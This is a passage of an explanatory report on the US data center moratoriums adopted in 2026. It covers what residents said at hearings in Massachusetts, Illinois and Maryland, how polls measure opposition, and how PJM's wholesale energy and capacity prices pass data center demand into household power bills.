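# Residents' objections to data centers in the 2026 moratorium hearings, and the evidence on power bills, water, noise, air quality and public input

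## Data centers, moratoriums and who regulates what

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Proposals for new data centers set off local disputes across the United States during 2026. In July, residents of Massachusetts, Illinois, Maryland and other states asked at council meetings for moratoriums, which are temporary legal pauses on accepting or approving applications. They raised concerns about power bills, water supply, noise, air pollution and decisions made without them. American law divides authority over these matters among local, state and federal bodies, so a town council has direct power over some of them and almost none over others.

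### What a data center contains, and why new ones are larger

Data centers are large facilities that hold the equipment for running computers and networks, including servers and data storage (Scott 2026, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*). The servers stand in racks and run on electricity from the grid. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which fans, chillers or evaporating water must carry outdoors. Backup generators, usually diesel, supply power if the grid fails.

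Companies ran data centers long before the AI boom. *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, traces them back to server closets in early office buildings and universities. Purpose-built halls followed, and in most places they used too little power to strain local supplies or draw much attention. Cloud computing then made data centers larger, and AI sped up that growth. Newer chips draw more power, as do the racks that hold them. Training a large AI model also spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, which favors putting them on one site. One project in Coweta County, Georgia, would cover more than 4.9 million square feet, according to *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026).

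Planners usually give a data center's size in megawatts (MW), a measure of how fast it uses electricity. A megawatt-hour is the energy used at a rate of one megawatt for one hour. An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or a steady 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt running all year matches about 830 homes. A 25 MW data center would therefore use as much electricity as 21,000 households, a 100 MW one as much as 83,000, and a 1,000 MW campus as much as 830,000, or about the output of a large nuclear reactor. These are upper figures, since few sites run at their full rating all the time. These annual comparisons are also a poor guide to strain on the grid at its busiest hour, when home use climbs far above its average. All US data centers together used about 183 million megawatt-hours in 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing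 back against data centers*. That was about 4% of the country's electricity.

A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually built for a single big technology company, but there is no standard size threshold. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) uses a minimum of 5,000 servers, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026), uses "typically more than 100 MW". Lawmakers set their own thresholds. New York State chose 50 MW, and the law firm Cuddy & Feder (2026) estimates that a building of that capacity typically covers at least 150,000 square feet. Montgomery County, Maryland, chose 25 MW, and thresholds in other states' bills range from 1 MW to 100 MW. A 30 MW project would therefore fall under Montgomery County's pause but not New York's.

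### How a local moratorium works

A city or county council usually adopts the moratorium, though in many New England towns the voters do so at town meeting. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of moratorium law in all fifty states, traces the authority for moratoriums to the states' "police power", their general power to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. States delegate part of this power to local governments, which can then write a moratorium as either a temporary change to the zoning code or a free-standing ordinance against a threat to public welfare. Judges defer heavily to both. Since the Supreme Court's 1926 decision in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*, courts have upheld a zoning choice if its merits are "fairly debatable". Councils more often lose on procedure, for instance by skipping a required notice or hearing, or by passing a resolution where state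 law requires an ordinance.

States differ in how much power they delegate to local governments. Massachusetts gives its localities broad home rule, which lets them act unless the state has forbidden it. Bommarito finds that Virginia and Pennsylvania bar local moratoriums. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium and instead ended by-right approval, the automatic permission for projects that fit the zoning. The authority of Texas counties is also in doubt. News From The States reports that Hood County's commissioners rejected a moratorium after a state senator wrote that they lacked the authority and threatened legal action. Hill County lifted its one-year pause after a developer sued.

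Most moratoriums last between a few months and two years. Charlotte, North Carolina, chose 150 days, Denver 12 months, and Manitowoc County, Wisconsin, and Montgomery County 18 months each. Harvey County, Kansas, stopped development through 2028. Where state law sets no limit, courts most often uphold moratoriums of six months to a year, according to Bommarito. Councils can also extend a moratorium. On November 9, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 30, 2027, Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

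Under Edmond's moratorium, for example, the city will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications that would allow anyone to build, expand or operate a data center there. Meanwhile, planners are supposed to study the effects and draft permanent rules. In Wiscasset, Maine, where officials proposed a 180-day pause, a resident told Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, that the town would have to spend that time writing its permanent rules. Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no end date and prohibits data centers, or some kinds of them, outright.

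Projects that already hold permits usually go ahead. In many states, an owner who has a valid permit and has spent money in reliance on it acquires a "vested right" to finish the work. A town that cancels that right may owe compensation, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Bommarito therefore advises councils to exempt operating sites, projects with approved permits and applications that were substantially complete before the pause began. Montgomery County's moratorium covers only projects without building permits, according to S&P Global (2026), and Charlotte's exempts existing projects. But of 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed, covering solar, wind and battery projects as well as data centers, 77% contained no exemptions and 59% never defined the use they were pausing. Vested rights can still protect a developer when a moratorium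 has no exemptions, since they come from state law and the Constitution, but the developer may have to sue.

### Who decides what

A moratorium works through zoning and building permits. Most of the other decisions that residents raised in July belong to someone else.

| Matter | Who decides | In Massachusetts, Illinois and Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, building permits and noise | Town, city or county; state noise limits may also apply | Local councils, planning boards and, in many Massachusetts towns, town meeting |
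| Retail electricity rates | State utility commission; for a municipal utility, the city or the utility's own board | Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities; Illinois Commerce Commission; Maryland Public Service Commission |
| Wholesale power and long-distance transmission | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), with the regional grid operator | ISO New England in Massachusetts; PJM and MISO in Illinois; PJM in Maryland |
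| Water | Local or regional water utility for piped supply; in many states, a state agency for large withdrawals | State environment departments license large withdrawals in Massachusetts and Maryland; Illinois allocates Lake Michigan water |
| Air permits for generators and turbines | State environmental agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection; Illinois Environmental Protection Agency; Maryland Department of the Environment |

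A city that owns its electric or water utility can set terms for a data center as a customer, as well as decide whether it may build. Elsewhere, a resident who wants lower rates has to persuade a state commission. One who objects to wholesale prices has to turn to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must keep wholesale and transmission rates "just and reasonable".

The wholesale row varies by location, since the places where residents spoke in July lie on three different grids. Each grid has its own operator, which balances supply and demand and runs a wholesale market. Maryland and northern Illinois, including Chicago and its suburbs, belong to PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, DC. Central Illinois belongs to MISO, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, and Massachusetts to ISO New England. PJM has the best-documented price increases, and its auction figures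 are directly relevant to bills in Baltimore or Chicago but cannot simply be carried over to Peoria or Boston. Within one grid, town borders matter little for wholesale prices, because a data center that moves from one Maryland county to the next still buys power in the same market.

### The spread by July 2026

Only a few places had paused data centers before DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025. Its resolution already cited diesel emissions, water demand, noise and electric rates. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that a year later, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Tyndall and colleagues cite polling in which the share of Americans who "strongly oppose" a data center nearby rose from 24% in August 2025 to 55% in May 2026. On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium,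 and on July 18, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states.

Unlike a town's moratorium, New York's measure pauses state permits. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order No. 62 directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain discretionary permits, including air, water and wetlands permits, for data centers of 50 MW or more. The order does not cover local permits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). It also exempts applications that the department had found complete before July 14, and facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide study of energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul has spoken of about a year,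 but the order sets no deadline, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026). The state legislature had passed a broader bill on June 4, with a one-year pause for data centers of 20 MW or more. Maine's legislature had also passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April.

The movement kept growing after July. By November 4, voters across the country had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026 and had chosen tighter control in 46.

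### Why the counts run from 54 to more than 300

Tyndall and colleagues wrote in July that local governments had enacted 54 moratoriums. Other reports in the same weeks cited a figure of more than 300 from *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*, published by the technology news site The Information. Much of the gap comes from differences in dates and definitions.

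The figure of 54 local moratoriums appears to date from spring. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), writing about a moratorium in Seattle, already cited a count of "more than 54" from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies. The Bipartisan Policy Center's report links to a Good Jobs First page on moratoriums. The count was probably too low even then, because Bommarito had found at least 24 data center pauses in Georgia and 34 in Michigan by April, a total of 58.

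The Information's count is later and broader. It includes permanent bans as well as temporary pauses and goes back to 2023, though most of the measures date from 2026, according to Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*. Such a total can include pauses that have since ended, and it is hard to say how many this one includes. The difference is large in Bommarito's inventory, whose companion website, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), lists 222 measures, of which only 148 were in force in April. The 222 also include pauses on solar, wind and battery projects, so they are not a count of data center moratoriums alone.

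Other lists use different criteria. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, but the true number is probably higher, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Georgia Tech researchers had found almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. Tilton used a broader list of nearly 700 local measures that FracTracker Alliance, a group that maps energy and data center projects, had compiled by August. It includes zoning updates and other protective ordinances, and 16% of the measures were not yet in effect.

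The best available figure for July is probably several hundred communities. Tech Brew's *Data center states are banning data centers* reported that the number of towns and counties that had "blocked or restricted" new projects passed 500 that month. In October, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a slightly lower number for places that had passed a moratorium or a ban, which suggests that the two counts used somewhat different criteria. Some older figures are also still in use. In August, the law firm McGuireWoods wrote in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) that local restrictions had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. Bommarito dates the same $64 billion estimate to early 2025, before most of the moratoriums existed.

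All of these tallies count governments or legal measures, so a pause in a county where nobody has proposed a data center counts the same as one that halts a 500 MW campus. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed the projects individually in October and found that most moratoriums fail to cover a project's site, permit or timeline, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

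## What residents said at the July 2026 hearings

News reports and written testimony record much of what people told four local councils that voted for pauses in July 2026: Westfield, Massachusetts; West Chicago, Illinois; and Prince George's and Montgomery counties in Maryland. A particular project prompted each dispute, but only Montgomery County's pause clearly applied to that project. Speakers in all four places raised electricity and water, and many were just as angry about how little officials and developers had told them.

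### Westfield, Massachusetts

The dispute in Westfield, a city in the west of the state, was over the Servistar project, a plan for ten data center buildings. WAMC's *Pioneer Valley communities continue to rally against data centers* (2026) put the project at $4 billion. The City Council had to vote twice on a moratorium. About 100 people filled its chamber on June 18 for a public hearing and the first vote. Residents packed it again on July 6, when the council unanimously gave final approval to a 365-day pause.

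The moratorium did not cover Servistar, the only data center then before the city. Servistar had a 2021 permit for its first phase, and City Planner Jay Vinskey said the moratorium would not affect the project while that permit was valid, according to The Reminder's *Westfield council supports moratorium to halt new data centers* (2026). The permit was due to lapse on October 19, 2026, unless the city extended it.

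The Reminder's *Westfield City Council approves data center moratorium* (2026) names ten people who spoke on July 6, none of whom opposed the moratorium. Richard Labrie said data centers relied on massive amounts of electricity and vital water resources, and he wanted firm zoning rules in place before any large campus arrived. Rachelle Randall, from neighboring Southwick, asked the council to consider the rising cost of utilities in nearby towns. Suzanne Paquette said closed-loop cooling systems, which recirculate the same liquid past the servers, use much more water than companies disclose. Donna Liese, whose name WAMC spells Lisi, had heard from people who live near data centers and concluded that one would harm Westfield. Jessica Britton told WAMC that the power demand seemed to conflict with the state's climate goals.

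Other speakers doubted the city as well as the industry. Ann Ripley said Westfield had a poor record of due diligence and asked whom residents could sue if things went wrong. Kathy Labrie told the councilors not to be fooled "by the gold they're dangling in front of you". Andy Montanaro asked them to ban non-disclosure agreements, which bind officials to keep a project's details secret.

The worry about health had a local history. In June, before the first vote on the same measure, Councilor Kristen Mello told the Planning Board that Westfield residents had already drunk water contaminated with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The city also lies in a bowl among mountains, where polluted air lingers, and she said its asthma rates were above the state average. The 12-month moratorium would give scientists time to study air currents and the city's aquifer, the underground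 layer that holds water for wells, and to advise whether any site in Westfield would be safe.

### West Chicago and Aurora, Illinois

The West Chicago City Council voted 12–0 on July 6 for a 180-day pause on new data centers and battery storage sites, according to *Data centers up for discussion tonight* in the local newsletter 60185 (2026). The Daily Herald later gave the date as July 20. July 6 is almost certainly right, because Govly's meeting summary, *July 6, 2026 City of West Chicago City Council* (2026), also records a unanimous vote.

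The California company Colovore was already building a data center on West Washington Street. Several council members found out about it only after construction had started, and then asked for a moratorium. The moratorium did not affect permits that were already approved, so Colovore could keep building.

Govly's summary lists water use, energy use, noise and health risks among the public's comments but does not name the speakers. A Change.org petition, *moratorium in response to west chicago data center* (2026), reproduces the city staff's recommendation, which gives their reasons in more detail. Staff had received many inquiries from companies that wanted to build data centers. They wrote that data centers can use large amounts of electricity and water, make significant noise from cooling equipment and put heavy demands on the grid, and that the zoning code did not address these issues.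 The council gave staff three months to report back.

About 50 residents came to a special meeting on data centers on August 10 and submitted 23 questions. Mayor Daniel Bovey said about half the questions came from people who "clearly do not want data centers", according to the Daily Herald's *Aurora, West Chicago compare notes on success of data center moratoriums* (2026).

The mayor of neighboring Aurora was the guest that evening. Aurora has five data centers and had paused new ones from September 2025 to March 2026. During the pause, it asked residents what worried them, and the city's *Data Center & Warehouse Moratorium Survey Responses* (2026) summarizes 136 replies from February. Respondents could choose any number of concerns and chose six on average. They chose higher utility bills most often, followed by water, high energy use, air pollution and noise.

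In written comments, residents most often asked for more distance between data centers and homes, schools and parks, suggesting anywhere from 1,000 feet to five miles. One person wrote that constant noise from an existing site was "unbearable" and ruined their sleep. Others complained that the city notified only people within 250 feet of a proposal. According to the Daily Herald, one respondent said the electric bill for a townhouse had jumped from $125 in August 2025 to $750 in September, though a single household's bill cannot show what caused the increase.

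Aurora's survey recorded the views of engaged residents and was not a representative sample of the city. Anyone who saw it on the city's website or Facebook page could answer, and staff emailed it to people who had signed up for an open house on the moratorium. The most replies, 21, came from Ward 10, where most of the existing data centers are.

### Prince George's County, Maryland

On July 7 the Prince George's County Council approved a pause of two years, or until it passes permanent rules. Carpenter, Hall and colleagues reported in the AFRO, a regional newspaper, that council member Tim Adams voted no because he thought two years was too long, and that three members abstained. The county executive had already suspended permit applications until September 30 under a separate order.

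The controversy began with a proposal to replace the former Landover Mall with 4.1 million square feet of data centers. Nature Forward (2026), an environmental group that opposes the project, cites a developer's estimate of 820 MW for the campus. It also warns that the council's pause may not stop construction there, because the project has already passed the approval stages the pause covers.

Taylor Frazier McCollum started a petition against the Landover project that had almost 24,000 signatures by the day of the vote. McCollum said more data centers would worsen the air, and that building them in rural parts of the county would further damage its ecosystem, according to the news site The Banner. The petition accused county officials of a lack of transparency. According to Nature Forward, a survey by the NAACP and its partners found that county residents were also worried about noise.

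Council members raised the other main concerns. Wala Blegay, who had served on the county's data center task force, said its work had left basic questions open, including how the facilities would affect the water supply. Council Chair Krystal Oriadha, who sponsored the pause but wanted a full ban, said residents were already paying higher electricity rates because of data centers in neighboring jurisdictions, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*. Oriadha said only national regulation could deal with the problem, "because the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in". The county is on the same regional grid as Northern Virginia's data centers.

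At the meeting, a group in neon caps and "Face the Future" T-shirts testified in favor of data centers, and one member called it a myth that the centers drain local water supplies. Greg Smith, a board member of the local group Sustainable Hyattsville, told the council that nobody was paying him to be there and asked whether others could say the same. Oriadha said the industry did pay people to testify. The Banner's report includes no evidence that anyone in the neon-capped group had taken money.

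### Montgomery County, Maryland

The Montgomery County Council voted 11–0 on July 28 for an 18-month pause on new data centers, a compromise between bills proposing six months and two years. Residents in the packed room held signs such as "We Can't Drink Data", according to MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*. The council also passed a zoning bill that bars data centers of 25 MW or more until the county decides where they may go.

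Atmosphere Data Centers, a California company, wants to build a campus on the site of a former power station at Dickerson, near the Potomac River. Most of the detailed arguments about the campus come from the council's June 16 public hearing on the two bills, which contributed directly to the July vote. Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles (2026) cited "extensive discussion and public input" when they called for a pause through legislation in *Data Center Legislation*, a memo to their fellow council members.

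Cheryl Gannon spoke in June for the Montgomery County Civic Federation, an umbrella group for neighborhood associations. Gannon (2026), in *Testimony of the Montgomery County Civic Federation*, put the Dickerson campus at about 360 MW and listed questions that nobody had publicly answered: how much Potomac water it would take during the hottest and driest weeks, how many diesel generators it would have and how loud they would be, and who would pay for new power lines and substations. Gannon added that the council could not protect households from those costs unless state and federal regulators also acted. In Gannon's experience, neighborhood groups could usually evaluate a big project only when it was well advanced.

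At a press conference on the day of the hearing, council member Kristin Mink put the proposed Dickerson data center's use of Potomac River water at 69,300 gallons a day, according to MoCo Monitor's *Dickerson Data Center Proposal Targets 69,300 Gallons Daily from Potomac* (2026).

Environmental groups wanted the two-year version or something close to it. In *Testimony* for the Montgomery Countryside Alliance, Taylor (2026) said the county needed time to study matters including costs to ratepayers, the strained grid, noise, vibration and effects on livestock. Darian Unger of the county's Sierra Club acknowledged that AI might help find clean energy and new cures, but feared that the Dickerson site could become an "energy hog" that pollutes the air and raises power prices. WTOP reported that Prabu Selvam, an emergency physician who was running for the council, saw no point in a delay and asked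 for no new data centers at all.

Private residents made similar points from their own experience. In *Testimony on ZTA 26-01 Data Center Commercial Uses*, Thomson (2026) described electricity bills that rose month after month, and worried about water use, air pollution and the lack of information about Dickerson. That testimony is from February and concerned the zoning bill that the council passed on July 28.

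### Where each concern came up

In Lansing, Michigan, a campaign group made most of the specific demands. Nicole Keway Biber of Clean Water Action asked the city to protect drinking water, forbid new fossil fuel emissions, strengthen its noise rules and refuse non-disclosure agreements, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*. If developers lost interest as a result, she said, "then good". The City Council voted 7–1 for a 182-day pause that took effect on July 27.

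In the table, R stands for residents who spoke for themselves, including those who lead local petitions. O stands for elected officials and city staff, and C for campaign and civic groups. A dash means the accounts of the debate contain no such statement.

| Place | Power use and bills | Water | Noise | Air and health | Secrecy and public input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westfield | R, O | R, O | – | R, O | R |
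| West Chicago | R, O | R, O | R, O | R | – |
| Prince George's County | O, C | O | C | R, C | R, C |
| Montgomery County | R, O, C | R, O, C | O, C | R, O, C | R, C |
| Lansing | – | C | C | C | C |

Residents themselves brought up noise only in West Chicago, where a data center has operated for about 20 years. Together with the comments from Aurora, this suggests that noise mostly worries people who already live near a working data center, while bills and water also worry people who don't. The evidence is thin, however, because reporters choose whom to quote, and Montgomery County, where residents did not bring up noise, also has at least four data centers.

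### The case that supporters made

Union representatives pointed to the economic benefits. Jeremy Dunn of Local 7 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers said a data center near Westfield would be "an injection into the local economy", according to The Shoestring's *Ban! Ban! Ban!* (2026). In Montgomery County, Lamar Mutts of the carpenters' union said construction would provide thousands of hours of skilled work at wages that could support a family. Both were mainly describing construction jobs, which end when the building is finished, an objection that many respondents to Aurora's survey raised.

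Tax revenue was the argument elected officials took most seriously. Sydney Harrison, a Prince George's council member, said nearby jurisdictions with more than 200 data centers got over 42% of their local tax base from them, but Harrison still wanted more research before the county allowed large ones. Aurora's mayor, John Laesch, said the city's existing data centers paid just over $1.9 million in property taxes in 2024. Servistar's agreement with Westfield could bring the city millions of dollars over 40 years, though it gives the company a steep discount from the standard tax rate. At the June hearing, Westfield resident Ray Frappier asked whether the moratorium was just another "not-my-backyard scenario" from the north end of the city, and who would make up the lost revenue for people south of the river.

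Business groups thought a pause would drive investment away. In *Expedited Bill 24-26, Buildings*, written for the Montgomery County Chamber of Commerce, Franco (2026) argued that data centers pay substantial taxes while making little use of local services. Franco called Dickerson an ideal site because it is industrial land next to existing power equipment and far from homes. The county's real estate agents also opposed both moratorium bills. In Prince George's County, Alexander Austin of the Chamber of Commerce accepted the need for careful planning but said two years was too long.

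Some residents agreed with them. In *Strong Opposition to Expedited Bills 19-26 and 24-26* (2026), Esther Wells told the Montgomery council that it could copy rules that already worked in neighboring counties instead of spending two years on studies. She also warned that the bills had no clear exception for the smaller data centers that hospitals, laboratories and government agencies rely on. The final measures partly met that objection by covering only sites of 25 MW or more. Food & Water Watch's *Montgomery County, MD Unanimously Passes 18-Month Moratorium on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) reports that data center opponents now want rules for smaller sites too. In Lansing, resident Brad Clark told the council to take the time it needed for new regulations but not to use the pause to keep data centers out permanently.

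Developers mostly accepted the residents' concerns and said they had dealt with them. Jeff Ferrell of Terra Energy, which owns the Dickerson land, told the council in June that the company shared the council's worries about energy, water and noise. In a letter in July, Ferrell and an Atmosphere executive promised that the project would pay more than $70 million for its own substation and buy all the electricity it used, The Banner reported. Servistar made a similar promise in Westfield, saying its campus would not connect directly to the local utility's distribution system and so would not worsen other customers' service or raise their costs. These promises cover the equipment that connects a site to the grid, but not the possibility that a large new customer raises the wholesale price of power for everyone.

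Some of the audience booed when Servistar's representative, Paul Corey, stood up at the June hearing, and Council President John Beltrandi soon cut him off. Beltrandi had asked everyone to discuss only the moratorium, not any particular project. The rule frustrated opponents too, since many of them had come to discuss Servistar's project.

### Whether the speakers were typical

Most Americans, like the speakers, oppose having a data center nearby. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which surveyed about 1,000 adults, found in March 2026 that 71% opposed building AI data centers in their area, and that 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. In June the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults whether they would favor or oppose a new data center "in your local area" to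 support AI, and 65% were opposed.

The poll closest in time to the hearings ran from June 16 to July 19. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 adults opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in February and March. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed data centers, while nearly everyone in Gallup's sample took a side, so Annenberg's lower figure does not mean that opposition had fallen since Gallup's survey. These polls are all national, so they cannot show what most people in Westfield or Landover thought.

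Speakers who wanted a permanent ban were less typical of voters. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters on July 17–19. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 57% preferred "clear rules" on transparency, community input and bills, and 23% preferred a moratorium. But the moratorium in the question covered all new data centers and had no stated end date. The local pauses in July were temporary, and councils adopted them to write the kind of rules that the majority preferred. Another question in the same poll is a better guide to support for a ban. Only 24% would still stop a project that discloses its electricity use, pays for its own grid equipment and goes through public review.

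University of Virginia researchers asked what one-time tax rebate would persuade people to support a data center. The median answer among those who did not support one was $10,000, but 22% wanted more than $1 million.

### Why the top concern depends on the question

When pollsters let people answer in their own words, opponents of data centers mention resources most often. Gallup did this in April with 2,054 members of its panel (The Verge Today, *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition*, 2026). Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, and 16% mentioned pollution, a category that included noise. Only 15% named higher utility bills, according to Pluribus News' *data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. In the University of Virginia's survey, opponents'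 most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment".

Bills and the lack of public input rank higher among people's concerns when a pollster supplies a list. ARI's poll asked voters how concerned they were about each of several effects. It found that 77% were concerned about higher electricity bills, and the same share about deals made without public input and about hidden taxpayer subsidies. Heavy water use concerned 74%, and noise 73%. The share who were "very concerned" varied more, from 53% for bills to 42% for noise.

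The two methods measure different things. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and most give only a reason or two. The pollster then sorts the answers into categories, which can divide a single worry between two of them. Someone who writes that data centers use too much electricity is counted under resources, even if they are mainly worried about their monthly bill. Gallup's categories for energy and utility bills could together account for as many as 33% of opponents, well above the share for water.

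When a poll gives people a list, they consider every item, including some that few would have thought of unprompted, such as how a town negotiates a contract. Agreeing takes no effort, so most items score high and the ranking means less. ARI's top and bottom items were only four points apart, and the poll's margin of error was two points. Some of the wording was also slanted. In one item, secret deals were "sidelining voters who deserve a say", though a plainer version without that phrase still worried 75%. Above all, people can rank only what the pollster includes, and ARI's published results contain no item on pollution or the environment.

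*How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 Pew Research Center survey that asked 8,512 adults whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad for five things. For the environment, 39% said mostly bad, and for home energy costs, 38% did. People who had heard a little about data centers were more negative about the environment than about energy costs (48% to 42%), while those who had heard a lot were more negative about energy costs (67% to 63%). People who attend council hearings have probably heard a lot about data centers, which may help explain why bills came up so often there. More respondents thought data centers were good than bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%).

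In a November 2025 poll of 1,000 people, researchers at Harvard and MIT looked at which expectations went together with support for a data center, rather than asking people for their reasons. About two-thirds expected local electricity prices to rise, but concerns about the community's quality of life counted for twice as much as electricity prices in explaining who was in favor, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Many people seem to expect higher bills whether or not they support the project. The poll was taken before opposition rose sharply, when supporters still outnumbered opponents by 40% to 32%.

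Some of the opposition may be about AI itself. Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First, citing a September survey, said that the trend reflected "growing concern about AI in general", according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). However, between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Frequent users of AI were much more optimistic about the technology than people who never used it, but 60% of them opposed a data center in their area, compared with 64% of nonusers. Dislike of AI may have brought some people to the hearings, but it does not explain why opposition grew so fast in the months before them.

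## How data center demand reaches a household power bill

Data centers in neighboring jurisdictions can raise electricity rates in Prince George's County, as Krystal Oriadha said in July, because households and distant data centers buy power in the same wholesale market. The best-measured link between data centers and household bills in PJM, the grid that covers Maryland and northern Illinois, is the capacity price. Power suppliers earn this price for being available during peak demand. It rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day in one auction and has been above $320 in every auction since. PJM's market monitor attributes 46% of the capacity costs from the last four auctions to data centers, though plant closures and rule changes also pushed prices up.

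### The parts of a bill

A household's electricity bill pays for four main things. Energy is the electricity itself. Capacity is having enough power plants ready for the hours of the year when demand is highest. Transmission is the high-voltage lines, and distribution is the local poles, wires and substations. Many bills combine energy and capacity in one "supply" charge, so customers may never see the capacity price.

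The table shows average wholesale costs across PJM, from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Monitoring Analytics is the market monitor, an independent company that audits PJM's markets. Distribution is missing because it is a retail cost, which each local utility charges separately.

| Dollars per megawatt-hour | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
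| Energy | 49.21 | 72.68 | +48% |
| Capacity | 6.39 | 19.61 | +207% |
| Transmission | 18.82 | 19.88 | +6% |
| Other | 1.73 | 2.32 | +34% |
| Total | 76.16 | 114.50 | +50% |

New demand raises the price of energy by bringing costlier plants into use. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the grid operator accepts generators' offers from the cheapest upward until it has enough power for the hour. The last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. An extra data center can therefore raise the price of every megawatt-hour sold in that hour, including those that go to homes.

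Energy made up $23 of the $38 increase in the table, but it is hard to say how much of that came from data centers. Electricity use in PJM grew by only 2.5% between the two periods. January 2026 accounted for nearly a third of the half-year's wholesale costs because energy averaged $155 per megawatt-hour that month, more than three times the spring price. Fuel and other consumables accounted for 58.5% of the rise in energy prices from 2024 to 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

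Transmission costs rise when a large customer needs new high-voltage lines. The customer often pays for equipment that serves it alone, while everyone on the grid shares the cost of wider upgrades. Distribution costs for other customers may rise if the utility has to build more, but they can also fall because the new customer helps pay for existing wires.

### From a demand forecast to a price

PJM buys capacity at auction for a "delivery year" that runs from June 1 to May 31. It normally holds the auction three years ahead so companies have time to build new plants. It has fallen behind that schedule, and the July 2026 auction came only about 23 months before the 2028/29 delivery year.

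The auction starts with a forecast of peak demand. PJM models ordinary demand from weather, economic growth and the appliances people use. It then adds large new customers that local utilities report. Most future data centers enter the forecast this way, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM now checks these additions more strictly. A project of 50 MW or more counts as firm if the customer has made a financial commitment and has, for example, a service agreement or a construction commitment.

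PJM then adds a reserve for heat waves, cold snaps and breakdowns. It simulates 40,300 years of weather and plant failures to find the reserve at which supply would fall short about once in ten years. For 2028/29 that reserve was 20% of the forecast peak. PJM also counts each plant for less than its full rating, because no plant is certain to run when the grid needs it. The reduced figure is called accredited capacity. In the auction for 2027/28, 100 MW of eight-hour batteries counted as 70 MW. After both adjustments, PJM needed about 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for every megawatt of forecast peak, or 156,013 MW in all.

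Next, suppliers offer their capacity and name the lowest price they would accept. Nearly all existing power plants must take part, so that owners cannot push up the price by holding plants back. PJM also limits the prices those owners may ask. Businesses that agree to cut their power use in an emergency can offer that reduction as capacity too.

PJM ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive and compares them with a demand curve, which sets how much it will pay at each level of supply. On the ordinary curve that Lahvis and colleagues describe, the price is at its maximum when supply is 99% of the requirement or less. It falls to half the maximum at 101.5% and to zero at 106%. An increase in supply of about 11,000 MW is therefore enough to take the price from its maximum to zero. Even after PJM's adjustments, the July forecast included 21,470 MW of data center demand, nearly twice that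 amount.

PJM pays the same price to every supplier whose offer it accepts, even the owner of an old plant who would have accepted much less. This gives owners an incentive to bid their true costs, but it makes a shortage expensive because the higher price applies to all the capacity PJM buys. PJM bought 138,318 MW in July, so each extra dollar per megawatt-day costs about $50 million a year.

### The price cap

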